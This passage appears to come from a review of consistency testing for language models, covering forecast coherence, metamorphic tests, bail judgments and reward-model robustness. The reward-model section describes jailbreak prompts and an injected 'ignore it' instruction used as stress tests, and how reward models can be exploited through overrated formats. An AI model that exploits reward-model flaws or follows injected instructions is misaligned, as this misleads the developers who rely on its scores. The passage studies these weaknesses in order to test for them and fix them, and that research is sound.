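In other items, the model must find the fault in a machine from an inspection log, or judge a claim with several parts, each reported by different sources. Some items give every number the model needs, while others use only words such as "usually".

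### Rewording noise and persistent incoherence

A residual may arise because the model's answers vary with the wording, or because its judgments conflict however the question is worded. To separate the two, Potash asked 60 items in three wordings. Residuals of 0.3, −0.3 and 0 average to zero, which suggests noise. Residuals of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2 average to 0.3, which suggests a persistent contradiction. An average of three still contains some noise, so Potash subtracts it:

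(persistent part)² = mean of (average residual)² − (noise)² / 3.

The table shows the results for seven models in log-odds. The last column gives the rank correlation between the size of the residual and the error of the direct answer.

| Model | Average residual | Rewording noise | Persistent part (95% interval) | Correlation with error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 0.62 |
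| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 0.53 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 0.49 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 0.55 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 0.40 |

The average residuals of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 correspond to gaps of only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. The persistent part can exceed the average residual because it gives large residuals more weight. DeepSeek, for example, was almost exact on most items but far off on a few.

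Gemini and GLM had the same average residual and about the same noise. GLM's residuals mostly scattered around zero, so averaging its answers over several wordings should remove much of the contradiction. Averaging would leave more of Gemini's contradiction, although the intervals for the two models overlap. A fixed correction would not help much, because the persistent residuals differed in size and direction from item to item. This matters for systems that combine many judgments, such as Scientist AI, which the AI safety nonprofit LawZero proposed as a system that predicts rather than acts.

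The residuals were small on the simpler items that stated every number, where the task is essentially a calculation. They were largest for multi-part claims described only in words, averaging 0.80 for Haiku and 0.64 for Gemini. The two models' residuals averaged only 0.11 and 0.08 when they diagnosed machine faults from verbal descriptions, so turning words into numbers was not the main difficulty.

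In one case, the contradiction exposed a specific mistake. DeepSeek had to estimate how likely a battery chosen at random from a group of 300 would be to keep its capacity if charged slowly. It answered 0.6735, which is 132/196, the share of the slowly charged batteries that kept their capacity. But technicians had used slow charging mainly on batteries from an older production line, which kept their capacity more often under slow charging than those from the newer line. DeepSeek's answers to the other questions took this into account and gave the correct probability, 0.605.

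### Larger residuals and larger errors

Within every model, answers with larger residuals tended to be further from the truth. When the residual was above 0.5, the direct answer's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when the residual was at most 0.1. The correlations that Paleka and colleagues and Andrews and Sarkar found across models could arise simply because better models do better on both measures. That can't explain a correlation within a single model, though difficult items could still increase both the residual and the error.

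Part of the correlation is mechanical. The residual equals the direct answer's error minus the rebuilt answer's error, so the direct answer's error is part of both quantities being compared. If the two errors were independent, normally distributed and equally large on average, this overlap alone would produce a rank correlation of about 0.37, barely below Haiku's 0.40. Both answers draw on the same records, so their errors are probably not independent, and 0.37 is only a rough guide to how much of each correlation is mechanical.

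The mechanical link is useful for finding unreliable answers. If the residual is 0.5, at least one of the two estimates must be off by 0.25 or more, even if nobody knows the true probability. But estimates with a small residual can also be wrong. When the residual was at most 0.1, the direct answers were still off by 0.21 to 0.41 on average, depending on the model.

The residual also doesn't show which estimate to trust. When Gemini's residual was above 0.5, its rebuilt answer was closer to the truth in 64% of cases. For Haiku and DeepSeek, the direct answer was usually closer. Across all items, the rebuilt answer was closer in 39% to 49% of cases, so replacing every direct answer with it would not be a sensible repair.

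Longer reasoning did not make the models more consistent. GPT-6.1 Sol used about 400 tokens of reasoning per answer, Opus about 500, and DeepSeek 16,900. These models differ in many other ways, so Potash also compared the three wordings of each question within each model. The amount of reasoning a wording led to had little correlation with consistency (−0.08 to 0.13).

The study is small. The average residuals come from 90 items, the correlations from 130 residuals per model, and the noise estimates from 83. GPT-6.1 Sol had only two residuals above 0.5, and Opus had four. The difference between these two models is not statistically significant, and neither is any difference among Gemini, GLM and Haiku.

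### What repair can guarantee

Making probabilities coherent guarantees a small improvement in their total accuracy, but not in the accuracy of each one. Suppose a model gives 0.7 for event A and 0.5 for "not A". The nearest pair that sums to 1 is 0.6 and 0.4. The table shows the squared errors before and after this repair.

| Outcome | Error on A | Error on "not A" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A happens | 0.09 → 0.16 | 0.25 → 0.16 | 0.34 → 0.32 |
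| A doesn't happen | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.25 → 0.36 | 0.74 → 0.72 |

The total falls by 0.02 either way because of Pythagoras' theorem. If we plot each pair of probabilities as a point, the coherent pairs form a straight line that includes both possible outcomes, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The move from (0.7, 0.5) to the nearest point on that line, called a projection, is at a right angle to the line. The squared distance to either outcome therefore falls by the square of the distance moved, which is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

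*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proves a general version of this result. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. The Brier score is one example. Under any proper and continuous rule, every incoherent set of forecasts has a coherent alternative with a better total score whatever happens. No other set of forecasts can do at least as well as a coherent one in every outcome.

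The guarantee doesn't cover any single forecast. In the example, the repair lowers the forecast for A from 0.7 to 0.6, which raises the error on A from 0.09 to 0.16 if A happens. The change reduces the error on A on average only if the true probability of A is below 0.65, the midpoint between the two forecasts.

In another example, from *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), a model estimates a 40% chance that a candidate wins by at least 1% and a 50% chance that they win by at least 5%. This is impossible because a win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%. Projection changes both estimates to 45%. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was exactly right and projection makes it worse, but the second improves by more than the first worsens, as the theorem requires.

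### Reconciling forecasts by their reasoning

Projection treats all forecasts as equally reliable. Yuan and colleagues trained a language model to use the reasoning behind each forecast to decide how to change it. Their method has three steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.7 writes questions related to the original one: its opposite, a ladder of broader and narrower events, and in some cases a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen. A group has about seven questions on average.
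2. GPT-5.1 searches the web and answers each question separately, giving a probability and its reasoning.
3. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reads all the forecasts and reasoning in the group and gives a new probability for each question.

They trained the smaller model on past questions with a penalty made up of three roughly equal parts: the Brier score on the original questions, the size of any contradictions, and the distance from GPT-5.1's forecasts.

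They tested it on 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws on prediction markets and public datasets. The Brier score improved by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. Contradictions fell by 82% to 90%, depending on the rule. The next table compares this method with simpler repairs and with versions that have parts removed. Negative numbers are improvements over GPT-5.1's original forecasts. The middle column covers probabilities that should sum to 1, and the last covers the rule that a broader event must be at least as likely as a narrower one it includes.

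| Method | Brier score | Violations of sums | Violations of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Without the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Without the penalty for contradictions | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Ten runs of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
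| GPT-5.1 instructed to remove contradictions | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The reasoning accounts for most of the improvement in accuracy. Without it, the method still removed most of the contradictions but improved the Brier score only about as much as projection did. The theorem did not guarantee projection's 2.8% improvement, because it covers all the questions in a group, but Yuan and colleagues scored only the original ones.

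Consistency itself seems to have contributed little to accuracy. The Brier score was about as good without the penalty for contradictions, and also when the model saw ten runs of one question instead of related questions. Neither difference from the full method is statistically significant. The full method's advantage in Brier score over a simple average of ten GPT-5.1 runs is not significant either (p = 0.21). The results show that a forecaster can become much more consistent without losing accuracy. However, when GPT-5.1 received only the questions, its forecasts and the rules, it removed every contradiction but made the forecasts worse.

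Averaging ten runs also shows how much of the contradiction was noise. If all of it came from independent variation between runs, averaging would reduce the squared violations by about 90%. For an event and its opposite, they fell by 76%, so most of that contradiction was probably noise. For sets of three or more alternatives, they fell by only 21%, which suggests that most of the contradiction persisted across runs.

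GPT-5.1 also forecast less accurately when asked about the opposite event. A perfectly consistent forecaster would get the same Brier score on both versions of a question, but GPT-5.1 scored 0.176 on the opposite versions and 0.152 on the originals. This gap fits the suspicion that the negation patch in ArbitrageForecaster harmed GPT-4o-mini's forecasts by averaging in worse answers. After the full repair, the scores were 0.141 and 0.138.

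### Training models to be coherent

Another approach is to train the forecaster so that its first answers need less repair. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model, mainly on about 52,000 questions generated from news articles. They rewarded it for correct answers and well-judged probabilities, but not for consistency. On 302 new questions, its probabilities scored better than those of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B.

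They then applied the ten rules of Paleka and colleagues to questions about events up to 2028. The average guaranteed betting profit fell by 15%, from 0.031 to 0.026. The paper's main text reports a 44% improvement, which doesn't match its detailed results. The profit fell for nine of the ten rules but rose by 46% for negation, one of the simplest rules. Training for accuracy can therefore improve consistency overall while making one kind of contradiction worse.

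Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, trained models directly for consistency. They had models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one session, with their earlier answers in view. A model's own answers contain no new evidence, so its probabilities should not drift in a predictable direction. But Llama-3.1-8B's probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers before settling. Fine-tuning the models to make their early probabilities match the later ones greatly reduced the drift.

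Fine-tuning changed Llama's accuracy by no more than about one percentage point on three benchmarks, but its effect on the probabilities was mixed. When the prompt included five sample answers from the model, the fine-tuned version had a better Brier score than the original on all three benchmarks. With only one sample answer, it had a worse score on two of them, and on one of those the score worsened from 0.298 to 0.357. Kim and colleagues conclude that reducing the drift makes a model more consistent but does not ensure well-calibrated probabilities.

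A model's internal activity may contain better probabilities than its answers. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) describes a method that extracts probabilities from a model's internal representations while requiring them to obey the rules of probability. The extracted probabilities were coherent, which suggests that a model loses some information when it states its judgment. The method worked better on models whose stated probabilities were already more coherent.

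In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes using the guaranteed betting profit as a training penalty, which could be calculated before the events happen. Andrews and Sarkar add that training on groups of related events might help, because GPT-OSS-120B was almost perfectly coherent when it received all the events in one prompt. Neither paper tests this kind of training. Andrews recommends the penalty only as an addition to other training signals, since absurd forecasts also avoid it if they are coherent.

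## Factual answers and judgments under rewording, negation and added facts

A language model's factual answer commits it to other answers, even though it usually comes without a probability. If a model answers that Canberra is the capital of Australia, it should name the same city when asked where the Australian government sits. It should also deny that Sydney is the capital and agree that the capital lies inland. A model that had only learned to complete the phrase "the capital of Australia is" could get the first question right and the others wrong.

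Follow-up questions like these are a practical way to test whether a model holds a belief, treated here as a pattern in its answers, or only repeats a phrase. A model that passes may have memorized each answer separately, and one that fails may still hold the belief, since people contradict their own beliefs too. But the more varied the questions are, the harder it is to explain a full set of right answers by memorization.

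### Early tests of linked answers

In an early test of this kind, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) gave BERT and related models the same factual query in several wordings. The models often gave contradictory answers, according to *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026).

Also in 2021, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues built BeliefBank, a memory that stores a model's yes-or-no answers together with rules that connect them. One such rule might be that if something is a bird, it has wings. When stored answers clash, a solver resolves the conflict by making the changes with the smallest total penalty. BeliefBank also adds relevant stored answers to later questions. Both steps made the answers more consistent and more accurate. However, only the system as a whole became more consistent, and the language model inside it could still contradict itself.

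In 2023, Berglund, Tong and colleagues described the reversal curse, in which a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" does not automatically learn that B is A. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, but could name the celebrity from the parent's name in only 33%. Both questions concern the same fact, so GPT-4 seems to have stored many of these facts in a form it could use in only one direction.

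*Drowzee* (2024) brought such tests together in one program. It collects facts from sources such as Wikipedia and uses logical rules to derive new questions with known answers. Zheng and colleagues list the rules as negation, symmetry, inverses and transitivity. An inverse rule, for example, can turn a fact about someone's mother into a question about the mother's child. Across six models and nine subject areas, between 24.7% and 59.8% of the answers were false. The program still needs a test oracle to start from, in this case a database of true facts, which it extends to more questions.

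### What half a million tests found

Most later studies put the relevant text in the prompt, so they measure how a model reads and reasons more than what it remembers. In the largest of these, *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* by Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, models failed 18% of about 560,000 tests. The models had four tasks: answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating how positive a text is, and naming the relation between two people or things. The failure rate was lowest for questions about a passage (12%) and highest for naming relations (32%). GPT-4 failed 14% of its tests, Llama 3 18% and Hermes 2 21%.

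The table shows how often some of the relations failed, averaged over the models and the tasks to which each relation applied.

| Change to the input | What the answer should do | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stay the same | 10% |
| Change capitalization | Stay the same | 10% |
| Add an irrelevant sentence at the end | Stay the same | 11% |
| Add spaces | Stay the same | 12% |
| Paraphrase the text | Stay the same | 17% |
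| Replace words with synonyms | Stay the same | 19% |
| Misspell words | Stay the same | 20% |
| Add a negation | Change | 27% |
| Replace words with antonyms | Change | 27% |
| Remove keywords | Change | 39% |
| Swap the two sides of a one-way relation | Become the opposite relation | 80% |

The first row is the baseline, where 10% of the tests failed even though the input did not change, because the models' answers vary from run to run and the program that compares them makes mistakes. Relative to this baseline, changing the capitalization had no visible effect, while paraphrasing raised the failure rate by about seven percentage points. These differences are rough because the relations did not all cover the same mix of tests.

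The bottom row resembles the reversal curse. If one person in a passage is another's father, swapping their names in the question should change the answer from "father" to "child". The models usually failed this test, which the researchers list among the relations with few false alarms. But the passage was in the prompt, so the models did not have to recall anything. They were probably not sensitive enough to which name came first.

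By contrast, the models almost never failed some tests of entailment. If sentence A implies B and B implies C, a model must not classify A and C as contradictory. The failure rate was 0% after rounding. This relation is easy to satisfy, though, because it rules out only one of the three possible classifications, so a model that never answered "contradiction" would always pass.

### Whether a violation points to a wrong answer

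The researchers used texts with known answers, so they could also check whether the model's original answer was right. In about 27% of the tests, the original answer was wrong but the relation held. In about 11%, the original answer was right but the relation failed, which usually means the answer to the changed text was wrong.

These results allow a comparison of how often relations failed when the original answer was right and when it was wrong. The percentages below are approximate because they come from rounded figures.

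| Task | Relation failed when the original answer was right | Relation failed when the original answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 12% | 13% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 18% | 21% |
| How positive a text is | 27% | 28% |
| Relation between two people or things | 31% | 34% |

The two rates are nearly the same within each task, so in this trial a violation barely helped show which original answers to distrust. For questions about a passage, roughly seven in eight wrong answers passed, typically because the model made a matching mistake on the changed text. The last row is the least reliable because the labels allow only one correct relation where several may be true. For example, David Bowie is both the singer and the author of "Space Oddity".

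### Where the false alarms come from

The researchers found that 62% of the violations they sampled were real faults. They sampled up to three violations from every combination of model, task and relation, so a relation with thousands of violations counted no more than one with a few. The share among all the violations could therefore be higher or lower.

The most common cause of false alarms was altering the text too much or too little. In one case, a program meant to add a spelling mistake to a question about Chile turned "capital" into "apitpul", which is so garbled that failing to recognize it isn't a fault in the model.

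The comparison of answers caused many of the other false alarms. A small language model scores how similar two free-text answers are. The researchers counted answers as the same if the score was above 0.8 and as different if it was below 0.4. In the question-answering task, 31% of the false alarms arose because the model failed to match "unknown" with a longer reply that meant the same thing. The thresholds also miss real faults. In a preliminary sample they kept 75% of the real faults, and the researchers accepted the loss of the rest to reduce false alarms.

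Rerunning a test does not reliably separate real faults from false alarms. Of the false alarms caused by a bad change to the text, 46% recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real faults. The bad change, such as a meaningless word, is still in the text on every run. Rerunning worked better against false alarms caused by mistakes in comparing answers, at most 11% of which recurred in all ten runs.

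In *LLMORPH*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026) describe the tool they used for the trial. A user supplies a model, unlabeled texts, a task prompt and the relations to test. The tool returns every pair of answers and whether each pair broke the relation. The share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task, so a user could avoid a lot of checking by starting with the more reliable relations.

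Cho and colleagues' main example is a passage that describes a cirque as the area where a glacier forms. GPT-4o had to name features formed by glaciers, using only the passage, and to answer "unknown" if it couldn't. It first answered "unknown", but changed its answer to "cirque" after the tool added some spaces. The researchers count the second answer as the fault because the passage does not state that glaciers form cirques. Glaciers do form cirques, however, so GPT-4o may have answered once from the passage and once from general knowledge. If so, it failed to follow instructions the second time, but did not hold conflicting beliefs about glaciers.

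An automatic filter can remove many invalid edits before anyone checks them. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, tested small models trained for a single task, such as labeling movie reviews as positive or negative. One model changed its label in 17.57% of cases when a program deleted the word that most influenced its prediction. The filter kept a case only if the original and edited reviews implied each other and the edited one was not much less fluent. The label changed and the edit passed the filter in just 1.71% of cases.

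The other changed labels were not all false alarms. When Chen and Besenk asked people to judge samples, 73.7% of the texts with a deleted word kept their original label, but only 19.3% were also fluent. Many were clumsy sentences with the same meaning, and a model that misreads those is making a mistake. The share that was both fluent and true to the original label was 74.1% when a language model removed or softened the influential word, and 8.6% when a program inserted misleading words at random places.

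The filter can also let through a change that clearly alters the meaning. One of the paper's examples inserts "albeit terrible" into a sentence that praises a film for its fresh perspective. The edited sentence's scores are well within the filter's limits, because the required score for matching meaning was only 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Reasoning problems in several versions

Rewording a question can also change how a model works through a problem. De Zarzà and colleagues tested this on seven open-weight models with 19 problems from fields such as physics, economics and statistics. Each problem came in eight versions: the original, a paraphrase, one with the facts reordered, a longer one, a shorter one, one set in a classroom, one set in a business, and one that added a contrast with a different scenario. The team included the contrast version as a stress test because it does not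 fully preserve the meaning.

The team scored each solution by how similar its text was to a reference solution, and counted a result as stable if the score changed by less than 0.05.

| Model | Average score | Stable results |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes 4 70B | 0.667 | 50.7% |
| Hermes 4 405B | 0.618 | 67.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.529 | 69.7% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.514 | 79.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.470 | 67.1% |
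| gpt-oss-20b | 0.445 | 27.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.441 | 64.5% |

De Zarzà and colleagues conclude that larger models are less robust than smaller ones from the same family, but their results clearly support this only for Qwen3. The larger gpt-oss model was more stable than the smaller one on every overall measure. The larger Hermes model had more stable results, but its scores changed more on average. Three families are also too few to establish a general pattern.

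The scores are also a poor measure of reasoning, because how similar two solutions are in wording doesn't show whether they reach the same number. Each model answered each version only once, at a temperature of 0.7, which makes output fairly random, so some of the changes are ordinary variation. The team also limited answers to 1,024 tokens. Models that reason at length, such as DeepSeek-R1, may have reached that limit before finishing, and a small change in wording could then determine how much of the solution appeared. The clearest result is that the contrasting scenario lowered every model's average score, by 0.088 to 0.449. All seven models date from 2025, so these results don't show how stable the leading models of late 2026 are.

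### Checking an answer by asking about its variants

The tests so far change the question. A tester can also keep the question and change the answer, then ask the model whether the new statement is true. Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations*, built a method called MetaQA on this idea. It has four steps:

1. The model gives a short answer to a question.
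2. The same model writes several statements that mean the same as the answer, and several that mean the opposite.
3. In separate queries, the model judges whether each statement is true, with "not sure" as a third option.
4. Each judgment that conflicts with the original answer scores 1, each "not sure" scores 0.5, and the rest score 0. If the average is at least 0.5, the method flags the answer as false.

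A simpler method, SelfCheckGPT, repeats the original question and flags an answer if the new answers don't support it. This can catch guesses, because they vary, but it misses popular mistakes that the model has learned. When a model answered that humans use about 10% of their brains, it gave similar answers each time, so SelfCheckGPT's score was only 0.2. But when the model judged restatements of the claim, it rejected most of them, so MetaQA's score was 0.75.

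An error in the second step lowered this score. One supposed opposite, that 90% of the brain typically goes unused, repeats the original claim. The model rejected it, and the scoring counted this rejection in favor of the original answer.

Yang and colleagues compared the methods on 1,582 questions from three collections, using a threshold of 0.5 for both. The table gives averages over the three collections. The first two columns of figures show how many of the false answers each method caught, and the last two show how many of the flagged answers were false.

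| Model | Caught by variants | Caught by repetition | Correct flags, variants | Correct flags, repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 31% | 70% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 | 69% | 38% | 61% | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43% | 38% | 72% | 58% |
| Mistral 7B | 33% | 15% | 61% | 52% |

Variants caught more of the false answers than repetition did for every model. Yang and colleagues also report that the flags from variants were more often correct for every model, but their detailed results show that the flags from repetition were correct slightly more often for GPT-3.5.

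For both GPT models, variants had the largest advantage over repetition on TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite common misconceptions. Variants caught 55% of GPT-3.5's false answers, while repetition caught 11%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 46% and 22%. The gap was much smaller on HotpotQA, where a question requires combining several facts. Variants caught 73% of false answers and repetition 59% for GPT-3.5, compared with 58% and 47% for GPT-4o. Asking about variants therefore helps most when a model gives the same wrong answer every time but contradicts it when the claim is reworded.

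Some of MetaQA's advantage over SelfCheckGPT may come from the setup. Yang and colleagues report a temperature of 0.1 for all their experiments. If this applied to the repeated answers that SelfCheckGPT compares, it made them more alike and put the method at a disadvantage. A threshold of 0.5 may also be stricter for one method than for the other. MetaQA caught more false answers at every other threshold the team tried, but a fairer comparison would set each method's threshold so that both raised the same number of false alarms.

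Another weakness is that a method can score well on their main measure, the F1 score, by flagging nearly every answer. F1 combines the share of false answers caught with the share of flags that are correct. GPT-3.5 answered 55% of the HotpotQA questions wrongly, so a program that flagged every answer would score 0.71. MetaQA scored 0.72 and SelfCheckGPT scored 0.70.

With GPT-3.5, MetaQA used about 1,600 tokens per question, close to the roughly 1,800 used by SelfCheckGPT, which asks the same question repeatedly. A single answer used about 100.

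Another method, DrHall, tries to make the model reach its answer in different ways, such as by reasoning step by step, answering in several languages or using outside information. According to Zheng and colleagues, it does this with six basic relations and three combinations of them. False answers should be less stable than true ones across these routes, so DrHall flags disagreements and can replace the original answer with the most common one. MetaQA only flags answers. Replacing them can correct errors, but it can also introduce one if most of the routes lead to the same mistake.

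All of these methods miss a false claim that the model accepts in every form. Zheng and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of checking for consistent meaning. Testing with variants still missed half of GPT-4o's false answers.

### Legal judgments and worse criminal records

Many judgments have no agreed right answer. Judges disagree about bail, and when a court jails a defendant, nobody can observe whether that person would have committed a crime if released. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues therefore tested AI models' legal judgments by checking whether their answers to related cases were consistent.

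Their first experiment used a BERT-based classifier that predicts from a list of facts whether a state violated someone's human rights. The team chose 500 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, had GPT-3.5 reword one fact in each, and checked by hand that the meaning was the same. When they picked the fact at random, the classifier looked very reliable, because the only predictions that flipped were some of those already close to 50%. But when they reworded the fact to which the classifier gave the most weight, half of its findings of no violation flipped, compared with only 7% of its findings of a violation.

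The second experiment tested a monotonicity relation, that a worse criminal record should not lead to a better outcome. GPT-3.5 decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, using real data from the United States on each suspect's demographic details, the reason for the arrest, and the number and type of earlier crimes. For every suspect, the team created ten others with a better or worse record by switching the current charge between a misdemeanor (a minor crime) and a felony (a serious one) or changing the number of earlier crimes. In 78 cases (5%), GPT-3.5 denied bail to the original suspect but granted it to one with a worse record.

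This failure was possible only for suspects whom GPT-3.5 had originally denied bail, so the rate among them was probably higher than 5%. But most suspects were tested in several comparisons, so the rate per comparison was probably lower. Fluri and colleagues suggest that the decisions were more consistent than GPT-3.5's forecasts because each case consisted of only a few facts, which makes a simple rule easier to apply.

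Whether a violation proves an error depends on what the bail decision should be based on. If it should reflect the legal seriousness of a person's record, an additional crime should never help. But if it should reflect the risk of another crime, the relation is an empirical claim that may be false. For example, if people arrested for a certain felony reoffend less often than people arrested for a certain misdemeanor, an accurate prediction would favor the suspect charged with the felony. This matters here because the prompts came from earlier studies in which people or language models predicted the risk of reoffending.

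The added fact must also leave everything else about the suspect the same. A person with three earlier arrests who appeared in court each time may be a safer choice for bail than a person with no history. The data did not include court appearances, but a model could still estimate them from the number of earlier cases.

Adding an earlier crime of the same type is therefore a safer test than changing the current charge, especially if the description states that the suspect has always appeared in court. Before running the test, it would also help to ask several judges whether the changed record could ever justify a better outcome for the suspect. If they disagree, a violation is a reason for a person to review the two decisions, but not proof that either is wrong.

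## Reward scores and stated preferences

To score a chatbot's answers, developers train reward models on people's judgments of answers. Nobody can look up the correct score, but a tester can check whether the score stays the same when only the wording changes and whether it falls when the answer gets worse. Some researchers treat a language model's choices between possible states of the world as evidence of its values, and similar tests apply to those choices.

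### How a reward model's errors spread

Like a critic's estimate for a control agent, a reward model's score is a value estimate. Many reward models learn from pairs of answers through the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

A one-point lead means a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead means an 88% chance. Only the difference between two scores matters, so a single score of 4.2 is neither right nor wrong.

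Selecting answers by these scores favors high-scoring answers, whether or not they deserve their scores, and so does training a language model on the scores. Suppose a reward model overrates a format that appears in 2% of a language model's answers. A sample of 64 answers contains at least one in that format 73% of the time, and the reward model may then pick it over a better answer. Training makes this worse because the language model learns to use the format more often. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *reWordBench* that reward models are especially likely to learn such accidental patterns because their training sets are usually small.

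### Twenty-eight changes that should not alter the ranking

Wu and colleagues started from RewardBench, a standard benchmark in which each prompt has a better and a worse answer. The best reward models ranked at least 95% of these pairs correctly. The team changed the texts in 28 ways and checked whether the better answer still got the higher score. They compared rankings because some changes could reasonably affect the scores. For example, putting quotation marks around both answers might make their style worse, but it should affect them equally.

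Nine of the changes are controlled edits based on fixed templates, such as adding quotation marks or a meaningless phrase, and preserve the meaning by design. Ten imitate everyday noise, such as typos, paraphrases and speech-recognition errors. These can change the meaning; for example, deleting a random word could remove a "not". The other nine target code, math or safety. Renaming variables doesn't change what a program does. Adding a "jailbreak" prompt, meant to make a chatbot ignore its rules, changes the request, but refusing a harmful request is still the better answer.

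The table shows the ranking accuracy of two of the ten models before and after some of the changes. Guessing would give 50%. Skywork-Reward scores each answer separately, while Skywork-Critic receives both answers and picks one.

| Change | Skywork-Reward (8B) | Skywork-Critic (70B) |
|---|---|---|
| Add quotation marks | 91% → 92% | 95% → 95% |
| Put the better answer before the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 91% → 82% | 95% → 81% |
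| Encode the prompt by shifting each letter 13 places | 91% → 66% | 95% → 86% |
| Delete one word | 91% → 89% | 92% → 90% |
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 92% → 82% |
| Replace letters with look-alikes from other alphabets | 90% → 59% | 92% → 59% |
| Swap the two answers' formats (math) | 95% → 73% | 97% → 83% |
| Label good code "bad" and bad code "good" | 93% → 22% | 99% → 42% |
| Add the other answer's code where it never runs | 93% → 15% | 99% → 49% |

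RewardBench can overstate a model's math ability. Every correct math answer puts the final number in a box, and every incorrect one puts it under an "Answer" heading, so a model could get a high score by recognizing the box. Among the seven models that score answers separately, the one with the highest original accuracy lost its lead after 18 of the 28 changes. One of the other models, Self-taught Evaluator, fell from 91% to 8% on safety questions after one of the jailbreak prompts.

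The change in accuracy also understates how many rankings changed, because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right cancel out. Adding a random Twitter handle raised the accuracy of a model called QRM from 71% to 80%, so this meaningless string must have changed at least 9% of its rankings. Counting every changed ranking would require no human labels.

Some of the failures may be false alarms. One test encodes the prompt by shifting each letter two places, but the instructions printed in the paper give the shift as 13. If the test used those instructions, they caused some of the errors on it.

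Other kinds of reward model have similar problems. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that judge whether a robot has carried out an instruction. Under one set of rewordings, some general-purpose models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, switched between "success" and "failure" for more than half of the robot's attempts. Models trained specifically to judge robots were much more stable. *EST-PRM* (2026) used 4,687 mathematical solutions to test five models that score each step. Some were mainly sensitive to the position of steps and others to added steps. The most accurate model on ordinary solutions was not always the most robust.

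### Training on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. For an answer y with a human score s and a paraphrase y′, training minimizes

(R(y) − s)² + 10 × (R(y) − R(y′))²,

where R is the model's score. The table compares this model with one trained only on the human scores.

| Test set | Ordinary training, original → changed | Paraphrase training, original → changed |
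|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The drop in accuracy became smaller in every category, and the benefit extended to changes the model had never seen in training. But the model improved less than the smaller drops suggest. For hard chat questions, the drop shrank from 16.6 to 8.7 points, and slightly more than half of that reduction came from lower accuracy on the original texts. On safety questions, the repaired model was less accurate on both the original and the changed texts.

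The repaired model also selected better answers. Wu and colleagues had each reward model choose the best of 64 answers, then used another language model, Llama 3 70B, to judge which choice was better. In another experiment, they trained a language model on the selected answers and compared its output. The repaired reward model won up to 59% of the comparisons.

Language models often prefer longer answers, so the team repeated the comparison on 100 to 250 pairs of nearly equal length. The repaired model won 57% and 58% of the direct selections on two sets of prompts, but only 52% after training, which is within the range of chance. The study had no human judges, and Llama 3 70B had also written the training paraphrases, so it may favor the style that the repaired model learned to accept.

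### Why a score must also change

A reward model that gave every answer a score of 3 would pass any test that compares scores before and after a harmless change. Its paraphrase penalty would also be zero, so only the human scores in the first part of the formula keep the model from learning to score this way. A model that always preferred the longer answer would also pass many of the tests, because typos and look-alike letters barely affect length.

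Testers therefore need changes that make an answer worse. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) sets two requirements for models that score mathematical reasoning. The score should not change when someone rephrases a solution, but should fall substantially when someone inserts an invented step or attaches the solution to a different problem.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, built both requirements into training with a method called Crome. A language model lists the qualities that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one of these qualities, and the reward model learns to score the better version higher.

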